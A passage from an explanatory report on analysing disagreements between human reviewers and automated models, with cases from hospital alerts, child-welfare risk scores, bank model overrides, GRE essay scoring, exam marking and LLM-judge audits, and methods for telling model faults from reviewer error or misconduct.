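The study probably overstates how well those two rankings would work elsewhere. The researchers built the word list from the same hospital's comments and had no separate set to test it on. They had also used comments to decide which rules to investigate, so a ranking based on comments would tend to match their findings. They acknowledge that the rankings predict which rules people would investigate, and predict faults only indirectly.

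The classifier took much more work than the word list and did only slightly better, so the hospital group dropped it. Comments averaged just 25 characters, and staff could read all of them every day, with the irritated ones highlighted.

Rubins and colleagues describe how this daily reading later worked at the Boston group and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. One anaesthetist's comment that a patient had "already received beta blocker" led staff to another rule that omitted carvedilol. Correcting the rule reduced its alerts by 97 per cent. Doctors also objected to a set of sepsis alerts, saying that their patients did not have sepsis. The team decided that the main problem was that the display did not explain why the alert had fired. A new display with the relevant risk factors and test results did not reduce the number of alerts, but clinicians seemed to find it an improvement.

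Each alert at both hospital groups also has a feedback button, which sends typed complaints to the team immediately. In one incident, staff loosened a rule about a type of antidepressant to take a screenshot, then accidentally copied the change to the live system. The alert began to appear for every adult patient. Complaints arrived within minutes of clinics opening, and the team fixed the rule within four hours. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 encounters. The override comments would not have reached the team until the next day.

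### Screening by number of overrides

The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, started from counts instead of comments. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, set out a procedure with three stages:

1. **Screen.** List the alerts that interrupt hospital staff and that staff dismiss without acting on them. The study left out drug-interaction and allergy alerts.
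2. **Identify.** Sort the alerts by number of overrides and plot each one over time, to find any whose frequency has at least doubled or halved. Ask a panel of clinicians and technical staff why each of the top alerts exists and why people override it. If the panel does not know, interview the people who maintain the alert and those who receive it.
3. **Correct.** Decide which alerts to repair first, then change what triggers them, how they appear or who sees them.

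Between January and June 2023, 11 of about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the 11 were steady throughout, and the panel concluded that four of these eight existed to meet regulatory requirements. The most frequent of the eight reminded doctors to check which medicines a patient had been taking before admission. It fired 303,166 times, and staff overrode it 99 per cent of the time because it appeared whenever a doctor opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

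Overrides of the other three alerts had risen sharply. One of these alerts warned that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions, and its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. The technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviews revealed that the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time. The clinic had designed the alert to give infection-control staff a list of patients to check, but had later begun to show it to nurses and doctors as well. Many nurses at the site were new and felt that the task was not theirs. Testing the rule could not have revealed this fault, because the rule was working as written. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to infection-control staff only.

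Sorting alerts by number of overrides finds the ones that waste the most time. An alert that fires ten times a month and is wrong every time would rank near the bottom, so reading the comments daily is more likely to find it than sorting is. The override rate would not have distinguished the three rising alerts from the eight steady ones either, since it was about 95 per cent for both groups.

### Checking allergy alerts against earlier doses

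Because nearly all the allergy alerts at the Alabama hospital ended in an override, Masud and colleagues looked for false alerts by checking which drugs each patient had received instead. Of 101,492 alerts in 2023, only 9.7 per cent concerned the exact drug to which the patient had a recorded allergy, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52 per cent had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital might be able to suppress between 52 and 70 per cent of the alerts safely.

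The lower figure is easier to defend because it excludes the 18 per cent of cases in which the patient had received the drug only before the allergy entry. In those cases, the earlier dose may have caused the reaction that led to the entry. Even the lower figure assumes that patients who received the drug tolerated it, which Masud and colleagues did not check. The earlier doses also depend partly on overrides. If a doctor dismisses an allergy alert out of habit and the patient gets the drug, that dose counts as evidence that the next alert is false.

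Poly and colleagues describe a case in which this reasoning failed. A doctor overrode an alert about vancomycin, an antibiotic, on the grounds that the patient had taken it before without a reaction, and the patient developed a rash. Masud and colleagues propose making exceptions for such drugs and searching clinical notes for reactions after earlier doses. The alert could also show the earlier doses so that the doctor can weigh them.

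### Alerts that fail to fire

None of these methods can find an alert that fails to fire, because it leaves no override or comment. The carvedilol mistake was found because the rule recommended a beta blocker to patients who seemed not to be taking one. If another rule used the same incomplete list of beta blockers to warn doctors against giving a certain drug to anyone on a beta blocker, doctors would get no warning for patients on carvedilol, and the override log would look normal.

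Faults that stop true alerts are probably common, because they can have the same causes as false alerts. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* that many malfunctions followed updates to medical code lists or upgrades to the record system. Removing a code from a list, for example, can stop a true alert as easily as it can trigger a false one.

The Boston group therefore also monitors how often each rule fires and tracks changes to its logic and codes. A sudden drop in firing is easier to notice than a gradual one. But a rule that has been wrong since its first day may fire at a steady rate and go unnoticed. To find that kind of fault, a hospital has to start from the patients. It could search records without relying on the rule's own code lists, draw a random sample of patients who should have triggered the alert, and count how many did.

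### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Overrides provide more evidence about a model that scores every case than about an alert, because people can also disagree with the model's low scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's past contact with public services. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

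The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most were the same or close. The fault created a rare natural experiment, a comparison that arises by accident. Researchers could not ethically have shown staff false scores on purpose.

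Staff overrode the tool by not investigating 34 per cent of all the reports it marked as mandatory and 43 per cent of those it marked by mistake. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Scores that were too high made little difference to whether staff investigated, except at the top of the scale.

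The investigations give some support to these choices. In the same 11-to-15 band, more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families. This is better evidence than the recalculated score, which only shows what the model would have predicted with the right data. But there is no such outcome for the families staff chose not to investigate.

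The study is good evidence that experienced staff can make sound decisions despite a faulty score. They had heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it is unknown whether newer staff would do as well. The result also would not apply to reviewers who see only the data the model used.

It is much weaker evidence that staff recognised the errors. The wrong zeros affected families with a history in the county's records, and staff could see that history. They may simply have judged each report on what they knew, as they had before 2016. They also don't seem to have noticed the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed it if the tool had shown the inputs behind each score, but add that staff might then have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

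Unlike an auditor, the researchers also knew beforehand which scores were wrong. An auditor in 2017 would have seen only that staff overrode about a third of the mandatory labels, and could not have known whether that was high. Errors on low scores would have been even harder to find in a log of overrides, because staff needed nobody's approval to investigate a report with a low score. The best chance of finding them would have been to take reports that staff investigated despite a low score and compare the model's inputs with the family's file, looking for inputs that were mostly zeros when the file was thick.

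### What US bank supervisors ask for

Banks use models to decide on loans and measure risk, and their staff sometimes overrule them. In April 2011 two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), addressed this in joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance treats any case in which users ignore, alter or reverse a model's output as an indication that the model has limitations or is not performing as intended in some respect (OCC, 2011). The supervisors ask banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how well the overrides perform. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, is "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

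The evidence from hospitals gives reason to doubt the first sign, since a high override rate may come from fatigue or bad timing. The second is more useful because it depends on results. If loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would have refused, and these borrowers default no more often than the ones it accepted, the model is probably too strict with similar applicants. The bank can't make the same comparison when officers refuse applicants whom the model would have accepted, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

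The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a version of the same guidance for other banks, warns that users are less likely to challenge a model's result when it benefits them. They also concentrate on the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay. A loan officer who earns commission, for example, has a reason to contest refusals but not approvals. A log of that officer's overrides would make the model look too strict whether or not it was. The guidance therefore asks banks to seek criticism from people outside the business line that uses the model.

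On 17 April 2026, the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which no longer mentions overrides. It still recommends monitoring models and comparing their outputs with real outcomes. It also describes user feedback as a source of business insight, but omits the warning that users' objections may be one-sided.

SR 26-2 is also narrower, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple rule-based software, so it would not cover a language model that reviews loan files or a fixed rule like those behind most clinical alerts. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for failing to follow it. Banks can still analyse overrides, and those that built the records to satisfy the 2011 guidance would lose an easy check on their models if they stopped the analysis.

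## Finding reviewer error and misconduct

Banks and hospitals mostly study overrides to find faults in a model, whereas exam boards more often use a model to find faults in human marking. The best-documented example is the GRE, a graduate admissions test run by the US organisation ETS. Two trained raters used to score every essay on a six-point scale. In 2008 ETS replaced the routine second reading with e-rater, a program trained on thousands of essays scored by people. It measures features that tend to go with high scores, such as correct grammar, sophisticated vocabulary and clear organisation.

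### Check scores for GRE essays

ETS used e-rater's result as a "check score". Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, bring together the studies behind the procedure, which had five steps:

1. A trained rater scores the essay.
2. e-rater scores the same essay.
3. If the two scores differ by half a point or less, the rater's score becomes the mark.
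4. If they differ by more, a second person reads the essay, and the mark is the average of the two human scores.
5. If the two people differ by more than one point, another person reads it as well.

As Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) explain in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*, an essay's mark always comes solely from human raters. Suppose a rater gives an essay 4 and e-rater gives it 3.2. The gap sends the essay to a second rater, who gives it 3, so the mark is 3.5, the average of the two human scores.

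ETS had considered averaging the human and machine scores, but the two differed systematically for some groups. In one sample, essays from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. The gap was much smaller for essays from Taiwan, which shares the language, so the researchers suspected that coaching schools were having candidates memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text. Human raters mark such text down for being off topic, but e-rater could not detect that it was. Averaging would have carried this error into candidates' marks, whereas using e-rater only to check the human score mostly leads to extra second readings.

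An ETS researcher tested the procedure using the marks of 5,950 people who had taken the writing test twice. The researcher used the marks from one sitting, each based on at least four human readings, as the standard for judging those from the other.

| How each essay was scored | Marks within half a point of the other sitting |
|---|---|
| One person | 72.9 per cent |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5 per cent |
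| Two people | 76.6 per cent |
| One person's score combined with e-rater's | 77.7 per cent |

The check provided about 70 per cent of the benefit of a second human reader. However, 41 per cent of essays on one type of question and 47 per cent on the other would still need a second reading, which limits the labour ETS could save.

Machine error causes some of those readings. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) biased the program to imitate training on weaker candidates. The need for adjudication rose by 5 to 8 per cent, although the raters had done nothing differently. The final marks moved closer to those from all-human scoring, probably because more essays had a second human reading.

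Disagreements don't reveal errors that the human and the model share. ETS found that e-rater tends to overvalue long essays. If a hurried rater does the same, the two scores will agree and nobody else will read the essay.

ETS may have since abandoned the procedure. *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) argues for combining human and machine scores instead. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) states that essays receive an e-rater score but not how it affects the mark. The test-preparation company PrepScholar says in *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* that ETS averages the human and e-rater scores if they closely agree.

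### Ofqual and AQA

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, does not allow AI to be the sole marker because its rules require human judgment. But its *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as promising for checking human marking and training markers. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson adds that using AI as the sole marker requires stronger evidence than using it for quality checks, and that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that a system is valid.

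AQA, the country's largest exam board, has been keen to use AI in this way. Colin Hughes, then its chief executive, said in Booth's *Only public confidence stopping us from using AI in marking, says AQA* that AI could start checking markers "pretty much tomorrow morning". In an early study reported by the education magazine Tes (2024), AI marks matched those of senior examiners on 80 per cent of shorter answers, such as biology questions worth three or four marks, and on 65 per cent of answers worth six marks.

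These figures suggest that a single disagreement would be weak evidence against an examiner. Someone who always gave the same mark as the senior examiner would still differ from the AI on a fifth of the shorter answers and about a third of the longer ones.

AQA planned a trial on live data from the summer 2024 exams to find "any aberrancy in the marking of particular individuals". The trial was for research only and could not change any student's mark. When asked whether it would be ethical to leave the marks unchanged, AQA replied that it did not yet know whether the method was robust. AQA does not appear to have published the results. Its *Partnering with AI to enhance fair and effective assessment* describes the work as still under way.

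### From single cases to reviewers

A reviewer's record over hundreds of cases is more informative than a single disagreement, which could be anyone's fault. ETS has studied this too. *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) proposed ways to monitor people and the program together, since the scoring of either can change. *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) applied control charts to scores for spoken answers. These charts, which come from factory inspection, plot a measure against limits that chance alone would rarely exceed.

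A simple version works for disagreement rates. Suppose a team disagrees with the model on 14 per cent of cases, and one reviewer has judged 400 comparable cases. The standard error, which measures how much the reviewer's rate would vary by chance, is:

√(0.14 × 0.86 / 400) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

Three standard errors are about five points, so a reviewer who resembles the rest of the team should disagree with the model in about 9 to 19 per cent of cases, or 35 to 77 cases. With only 50 cases, the range would run from zero to almost 29 per cent, so only a reviewer with a very high disagreement rate would stand out.

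About one reviewer in 370 would fall outside these limits by chance. A company that checks 100 reviewers every month should therefore expect about three false alarms a year. With limits of two standard errors, it should expect more than 50.

The limits allow only for chance. With 4,000 cases they would narrow to 12.4 to 15.6 per cent, and a reviewer with a steady rate of 16 per cent would probably fall outside them. That reviewer differs from the team, but perhaps not enough to matter. An organisation with many cases per reviewer should therefore also decide how large a difference is worth investigating.

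### Case mix

The calculation assumes that reviewers handle comparable cases, which they often don't. Suppose that a quarter of the cases in the team above are hard, and that reviewers disagree with the model on 32 per cent of hard cases and 8 per cent of routine ones. This gives the team's overall rate of 14 per cent. Two reviewers with 400 cases each then have the following records.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
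|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 200 | 400 |
| Hard cases | 200 | 0 |
| Disagreements | 84 (21 per cent) | 60 (15 per cent) |
| Disagreements expected for this mix | 80 | 32 |
| Range within three standard errors | 57 to 103 | 16 to 48 |

The unadjusted limits would flag A but not B. After adjustment, A has close to the expected number of disagreements, and B has nearly twice as many as colleagues would have on the same kind of work.

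Organisations often create such differences on purpose. The Texas Education Agency, for example, uses a program to score pupils' answers and sends the answers scored with low confidence to people. In a 2024 study, the agency found that the program did not perform well on these answers. A person who marks mainly these answers will often disagree with the program, however well they mark.

GRE raters who were assigned many essays from mainland China would also have disagreed with e-rater more often. Comparing them with other raters of essays from the same place would correct for this. The comparison would still reveal a rater who was harsher on those candidates than colleagues were, but it would hide a prejudice that the whole team shared, because that prejudice would be part of the baseline.

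Allocating cases to reviewers at random is better than any adjustment, because an auditor can adjust only for recorded differences between cases. Where specialists must take the hard cases, an organisation can still allocate some of the work at random and compare reviewers on that.

### Direction and size

Disagreements also have a direction. Suppose the team's disagreements are split evenly between marks above and below the model's, and one reviewer disagrees in 56 of 400 cases, which is exactly the average rate. If 46 of those 56 marks are below the model's, the reviewer is almost certainly harsher than colleagues, because chance would rarely put more than 39 below.

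Reviewers have to be compared with their colleagues, because a model can itself be lenient or strict. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) found that a language model was more lenient than human raters and an older type of machine-learning model was stricter, so the same rater would look harsh compared with the first and lenient compared with the second. Models used in content moderation also differ in this way. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, cite research in which some older models, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few messages abusive, while others, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many.

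High agreement does not rule out a difference in severity either. An examiner who gives every essay one mark less than the model ranks the essays in the same order, so the correlation between their marks is perfect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes this point about human raters and audits language models for severity in the same way.

The size of a disagreement also matters. No More Marking is a company that runs national writing assessments in which judges compare pieces of work. Its *Can you find the AI howler?* reports 80 to 85 per cent agreement between people and AI. In one of the disagreements, the AI scored the two pieces 643 and 644, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 40. Ten disagreements as small as that are no reason to investigate a reviewer, but ten large ones may be.

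### Seeded cases

Comparing reviewers with one another will not reveal a mistake that the whole team makes. The usual remedy is to mix in cases with settled answers, without telling reviewers which they are. Testing organisations also use such cases openly. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* describes sets of essays meant to show whether raters have understood the scoring guide. A rater who does well on an open test but badly on hidden cases probably understands the rules but isn't applying them carefully enough.

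Seeded cases take up time that reviewers could spend on real ones, so teams seldom use many. Suppose each reviewer gets 40, and reviewers average two mistakes each. About one reviewer in 20 would make five or more by chance, but fewer than one in 1,000 would make eight or more. Five mistakes are therefore a reason to give the reviewer more seeded cases, and eight are a good reason to look at the reviewer's other work.

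Seeding may not be the most efficient use of the time. Pinot de Moira (2010), in *Identifying Errant Markers*, modelled two systems for AQA and concluded that having pairs of examiners mark the same work was more likely to identify an errant marker than seeding was. The study also found that checking only a sample of work does little to make marks more reliable directly, and mainly helps find markers who need retraining.

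A model's score could replace the second examiner's at much lower cost, but it is a less certain standard. Shin, Wolfe and Wilson (2019), in *Human rater monitoring with automated scoring engines*, judged individual raters against two sets of target scores, one of them from a scoring program. They warned that the program's scores might not be stable enough to estimate several kinds of rater error at once. An organisation can use the model to choose which reviewers to check, then check their work against settled cases.

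### Telling the explanations apart

Once a reviewer stands out, the pattern of disagreements can suggest why.

| Explanation | Likely pattern in the log | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Errors in both directions, even on easy cases, often after very short readings | The reviewer gives a different answer when the same case comes back |
| Severity or leniency | Most differences in one direction and of similar size | The reviewer still ranks cases in the right order |
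| Honest dissent | Differences concentrated on one rule or type of case, with the same reason each time | Colleagues or a blind panel sometimes reach the same answer |
| Bias | Harsher or softer decisions for one group of people | The difference remains between cases that are otherwise alike |
| Deliberate misconduct | Unusual decisions that benefit the reviewer or particular people, or answers copied from elsewhere | Payments, messages, access records or an admission |

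*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) describes two further habits. Some raters give nearly everything a middling score, which makes them too generous to weak work and too hard on strong work. Others let their general impression of a piece affect their score on every criterion. A reviewer with the first habit can still have a normal average score, so an auditor has to compare the reviewer's scores with the model's separately for weak, average and strong work.

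Bias can also leave both the rate and the direction of disagreement looking normal. Suppose a loan officer handles 200 applications from each of two groups. The officer approves 28 people in the first group whom the model would refuse, and refuses 28 in the second whom it would approve. The overall record shows 56 disagreements in 400 cases, split evenly between approvals and refusals, as expected from the team's figures, so the bias is visible only when the disagreements are broken down by group.

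Honest dissent is the cause of disagreement that organisations are most likely to punish by mistake, because a conscientious reviewer who thinks the model is wrong about a category will disagree with it every time. The rule itself may be at fault. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a scoring guide that asked for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with details that "clearly support the argument". The revised version asked only for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement between raters by up to 30 per cent. Some raters who seemed inaccurate under the original guide may have interpreted "thorough" differently.

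In content moderation, reviewers may differ because the same words affect them differently. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which people who tend to put themselves down labelled significantly more messages as harmful. A moderator like that might look severe in the log when they are actually noticing insults that others miss.

### Overrides in lending, courts and hiring

Bank examiners have long treated overrides as a possible sign of discrimination. The risk factors in the fair-lending examination procedures that US agencies issued in 2009 include a high percentage of overrides of credit-score cutoffs and a lack of clear guidance on when staff may make exceptions. Staff can override a cutoff by approving an applicant whose score is too low or refusing one whose score is high enough. If white applicants receive most of these approvals and minority applicants most of these refusals, the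 bank needs to explain the difference.

In 1999 the US Justice Department brought a case of this sort against Deposit Guaranty National Bank in Mississippi. It alleged that the bank had given staff wide freedom to override credit scores on home-improvement loans, and that black applicants had received worse treatment as a result. The bank settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

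A difference in override rates is only the start of an examination. Examiners can use the override log to choose which files to open, but they have to compare individual files to see whether the bank refused minority applicants while approving others who were no better qualified. A white applicant with a low score may have had a large deposit that the score ignored.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about releasing defendants before trial. When overriding, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of these did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. A court that flagged judges by override rate alone could not tell these groups apart, and might discourage the judges whose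 overrides were most useful.

Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied judges' bail decisions in Kentucky after the state began to recommend release without cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges were more likely to override this recommendation for black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Part of the statewide gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the new policy more closely. But a gap remained when Albright compared decisions by the same judge. An auditor therefore needs to compare how each reviewer treats different groups before attributing an overall difference to individual bias.

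In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. They found that managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the applicants were similar. This suggests that many of the exceptions came from bias or error, but it does not show that any particular exception was a mistake or that a manager acted in bad faith. Length of employment is only one measure of a good hire.

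### Reviewers who copy the model

Some misconduct produces too little disagreement, as when reviewers secretly have a language model do their work. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, they estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The study had only 44 workers, and summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot. Even so, an organisation that pays people for independent labels has reason to worry that some may come from a model.

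A worker who pastes in a model's answers will usually agree with a similar model. A disagreement log would make that worker look like one of the best on the team, so auditors should investigate unusually low disagreement rates as well as high ones. In the earlier example, fewer than 35 disagreements in 400 cases would be suspicious.

The most useful seeded cases for this purpose are ones the model gets wrong. Suppose careful reviewers repeat the model's mistake on three of 20 such cases, and one reviewer repeats it on 18. If reviewers could see the model's answers, automation bias could explain the difference. If the readings were supposed to be blind, copying becomes much more likely, though the reviewer could have seen the answers by accident. What the rules allowed also matters, because a reviewer who used a chatbot to correct their English has done something different from one who asked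 it for the label.

### Why a flag is not proof

Even a good test will mostly flag innocent people if misconduct is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reviewers misbehave, and a test catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags eight guilty reviewers and about 50 innocent ones, so only about 14 per cent of those flagged are guilty. If one reviewer in 1,000 misbehaved, the share would be less than 2 per cent.

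A second test can help a great deal. If it were just as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 72 per cent of the reviewers who failed both would be guilty. Repeating the same test next month wouldn't give independent errors, because a reviewer flagged for taking hard cases or disagreeing with a bad rule will still be doing so. The second test needs to use a different kind of evidence. For example, a reviewer flagged for an unusual disagreement rate could be tested with hidden seeded cases.

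Logs of disagreements between reviewers and models have led to few documented findings of deliberate misconduct. The studies of judges and managers concern poor or biased judgment, and the research on Mechanical Turk estimated how common copying was without proving it against anyone. Employers may deal with cases privately or seldom look for them. Nobody has good figures for how often a flag from these logs leads to a proven offence, and the 1 per cent above is only an illustration.

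A better-documented case involves a different kind of record, erasures on school tests. In 2009, officials in Georgia counted how often pupils' wrong answers on state tests had been changed to right ones. They flagged classrooms more than three standard deviations above the state average, many of them in Atlanta. Investigators then interviewed teachers and collected documents, and in 2011 they named 178 teachers and principals in the city, of whom 82 had confessed. The investigators could use the erasures to decide where to look, but not to identify who had changed the answers.

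### What an accusation needs

An organisation can protect the people affected before it decides whether the reviewer did anything wrong. A flag is enough reason to have someone else re-read a sample of the reviewer's cases and correct any mistakes. It may also justify giving the reviewer less sensitive work for a short time, if managers make clear that this is not a punishment.

The organisation should first rule out explanations unrelated to conduct, such as a new model version, an unusual mix of cases or a change in the rules. It should then mix the reviewer's cases with similar ones from colleagues and ask people who don't know who is under suspicion to re-read them. The sample should include cases where the reviewer agreed with the model, since a dishonest reviewer may have accepted a model's mistake because it suited them. If the re-reading confirms a pattern of errors, it shows that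 the decisions were wrong, but not that the reviewer intended them to be. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, for example a family connection to the applicants who benefited.

The reviewer should have a chance to reply before anyone reaches a conclusion. Under the US fair-lending procedures, examiners present their comparisons to the bank and assess its explanation. Under the Acas code on disciplinary procedures in Britain, employers should establish the facts, tell the employee about the problem, hear the employee's side and allow an appeal. An employer relying on a disagreement log should give the reviewer the individual cases, the model's answers and version, and the calculation behind the flag. A reviewer who is told only that their "score" was abnormal cannot point out, for example, that half the cases came from the hardest category.

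Someone other than the manager who raised the suspicion should make the decision, and should be able to overrule the statistics. The organisation should also settle in advance who is accountable for the original decisions. AQA's *AI and exam marking* describes a hypothetical case in which an examiner overrides an AI mark as too high and the school appeals against the lower grade. A successful appeal shows that the examiner's mark was wrong, but even honest examiners sometimes get marks wrong. The board should add the result to the examiner's record alongside the overrides that nobody appealed, and have some of those re-marked too, or the record will show only the examiner's failures.

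## Using disagreements to correct rules, labels and models

Few disagreements lead to an investigation of anyone's conduct, but most that an organisation settles call for a correction. If the reviewer was wrong, a supervisor can go through the case with them and retrain them if the mistake recurs. If the guideline allowed both answers, someone should rewrite it. If the model was wrong, its developers can change its instructions, training data or code. Choosing the wrong correction can do harm. For example, if nobody has decided whether blood left over from operations counts as a bleed, a hospital that retrains its detector to ignore such blood settles a clinical question without asking its clinicians.

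Counting disagreements by cause shows which correction would remove the most of them. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites*, Alashwali and Alhuzali (2026) answered four questions about the privacy policies of 91 shopping sites in Saudi Arabia and compared their answers with those of GPT-5, a language model. The answers differed in 66 of 364 cases. The researchers attributed four of these differences to their own mistakes, such as overlooking a sentence in a 5,930-word policy, and two to the model, which had mistaken contact details in a page's footer for a complaints procedure. In the other 60 cases, the model had interpreted the question or the policy more strictly or more loosely than the researchers had.

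One question produced 38 of those 60 differences of interpretation. It asked whether customers could obtain a copy of their data "in a readable and clear format". In 31 of the 38 cases, the researchers accepted the policy because it offered a copy, while the model also required the policy to meet the condition about format. Rewording this question might have removed those 31 disagreements, whereas correcting every outright error by either side would have removed six. Alashwali and Alhuzali classified their own disagreements with the model, so they may have favoured their own side. They also used their own reading as the standard when they calculated the model's accuracy, so their figure of 83 per cent counts all 60 differences of interpretation as errors by the model.

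### A system with all three routes

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao of Meta, 2026) describes a system that uses all three routes. The system grades conversations between businesses' chatbots and customers. An LLM judge and a human reviewer first grade each sampled conversation separately, and their grade stands if they agree. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both grades and the judge's reasoning, and decides. The best annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them. Depending on its cause, the disagreement leads to a correction for the reviewer, a revised guideline or a change to the judge.

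The guidelines also separate conversations where the chatbot had the information it needed but answered badly from those where the business never supplied the information. If a customer asks about delivery times and the shop has not provided any, retraining the chatbot will not help, and someone has to ask the shop for them.

The company also uses settled cases to refresh the sets of known-answer cases it tests reviewers with. It puts some of these test cases into the normal queue unannounced. Before releasing each new version of the judge, the company tests it on a separate, fixed set.

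Luo and Gao measure accuracy as the share of real faults that a judge or reviewer catches minus the share of sound conversations that they wrongly fault. A perfect score is 1, and 0 is no better than chance. At the first audit, the LLM judge scored −0.02 on whether the chatbot was to blame for a failure, although it had been in use for more than a year. After three further audits, it scored 0.55. Its score on whether information was missing rose from 0.30 to 0.69.

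The human reviewers improved too. Over four and a half months, on one chatbot in one region, their scores rose by 0.11 to 0.16, while the judge's rose by 0.17 to 0.55. Regular tests led the company to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. When accuracy fell on one product, an investigation raised the share of failed conversations that reviewers caught from 58 to 80 per cent.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show which routes worked. The company changed its guidelines, judge, training and audit samples during the same period, and it had no comparison group. Some of the recoveries might have happened anyway, because an unusually bad reading tends to be followed by a better one.

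The gains also stopped, with scores mostly flat over the next ten weeks and the judge down 0.07 on missing information. After that, the reviewers' labels matched the audit's answers exactly, which Luo and Gao sensibly treat as a breakdown in the measurement rather than perfect reviewing. When the reviewers and the judge make the same error, the system also leaves it uncorrected unless a separate audit finds it.

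### Finding unclear rules

Content moderators were already using disagreements to revise guidelines. In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* described a procedure for testing a draft policy with GPT-4, then the company's leading model. Policy experts write the policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and rewrite it. They repeat the process until satisfied with the policy.

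OpenAI said this cut the time to develop a policy from months to hours. But a rule that experts have rewritten until GPT-4 agrees with them is not necessarily clearer to human moderators or users. It may also fit the chosen examples too closely, so the experts need new examples for a final test.

Asking a model which rule it relied on can help to locate unclear passages in a policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two models judged posts from the social network Bluesky and cited the parts of its policy that supported their decisions. The models tended to cite the same rules when they reached the same decision, but their citations diverged when they disagreed. On posts that one model called rude and the other safe, for example, the first more often cited the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it. A policy team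 could start by clarifying when the exceptions apply. The citations only suggest where to look, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

By 2026 there was also better evidence that people and models tend to disagree about the same texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text was about taxes. Three people and 13 language models answered each question for the same 100 texts, using the same written rules. The researchers then set aside one person's answers and checked whether the other two people agreed.

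| | Models matched the third person when the other two agreed | When the other two disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 89 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 81 per cent | 65 per cent |

The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people. If a reviewer's colleagues would also be split on a case, the reviewer's disagreement with a model is therefore weaker evidence that either is wrong. An organisation can find such cases cheaply by running several models and sending people the cases on which the models disagree.

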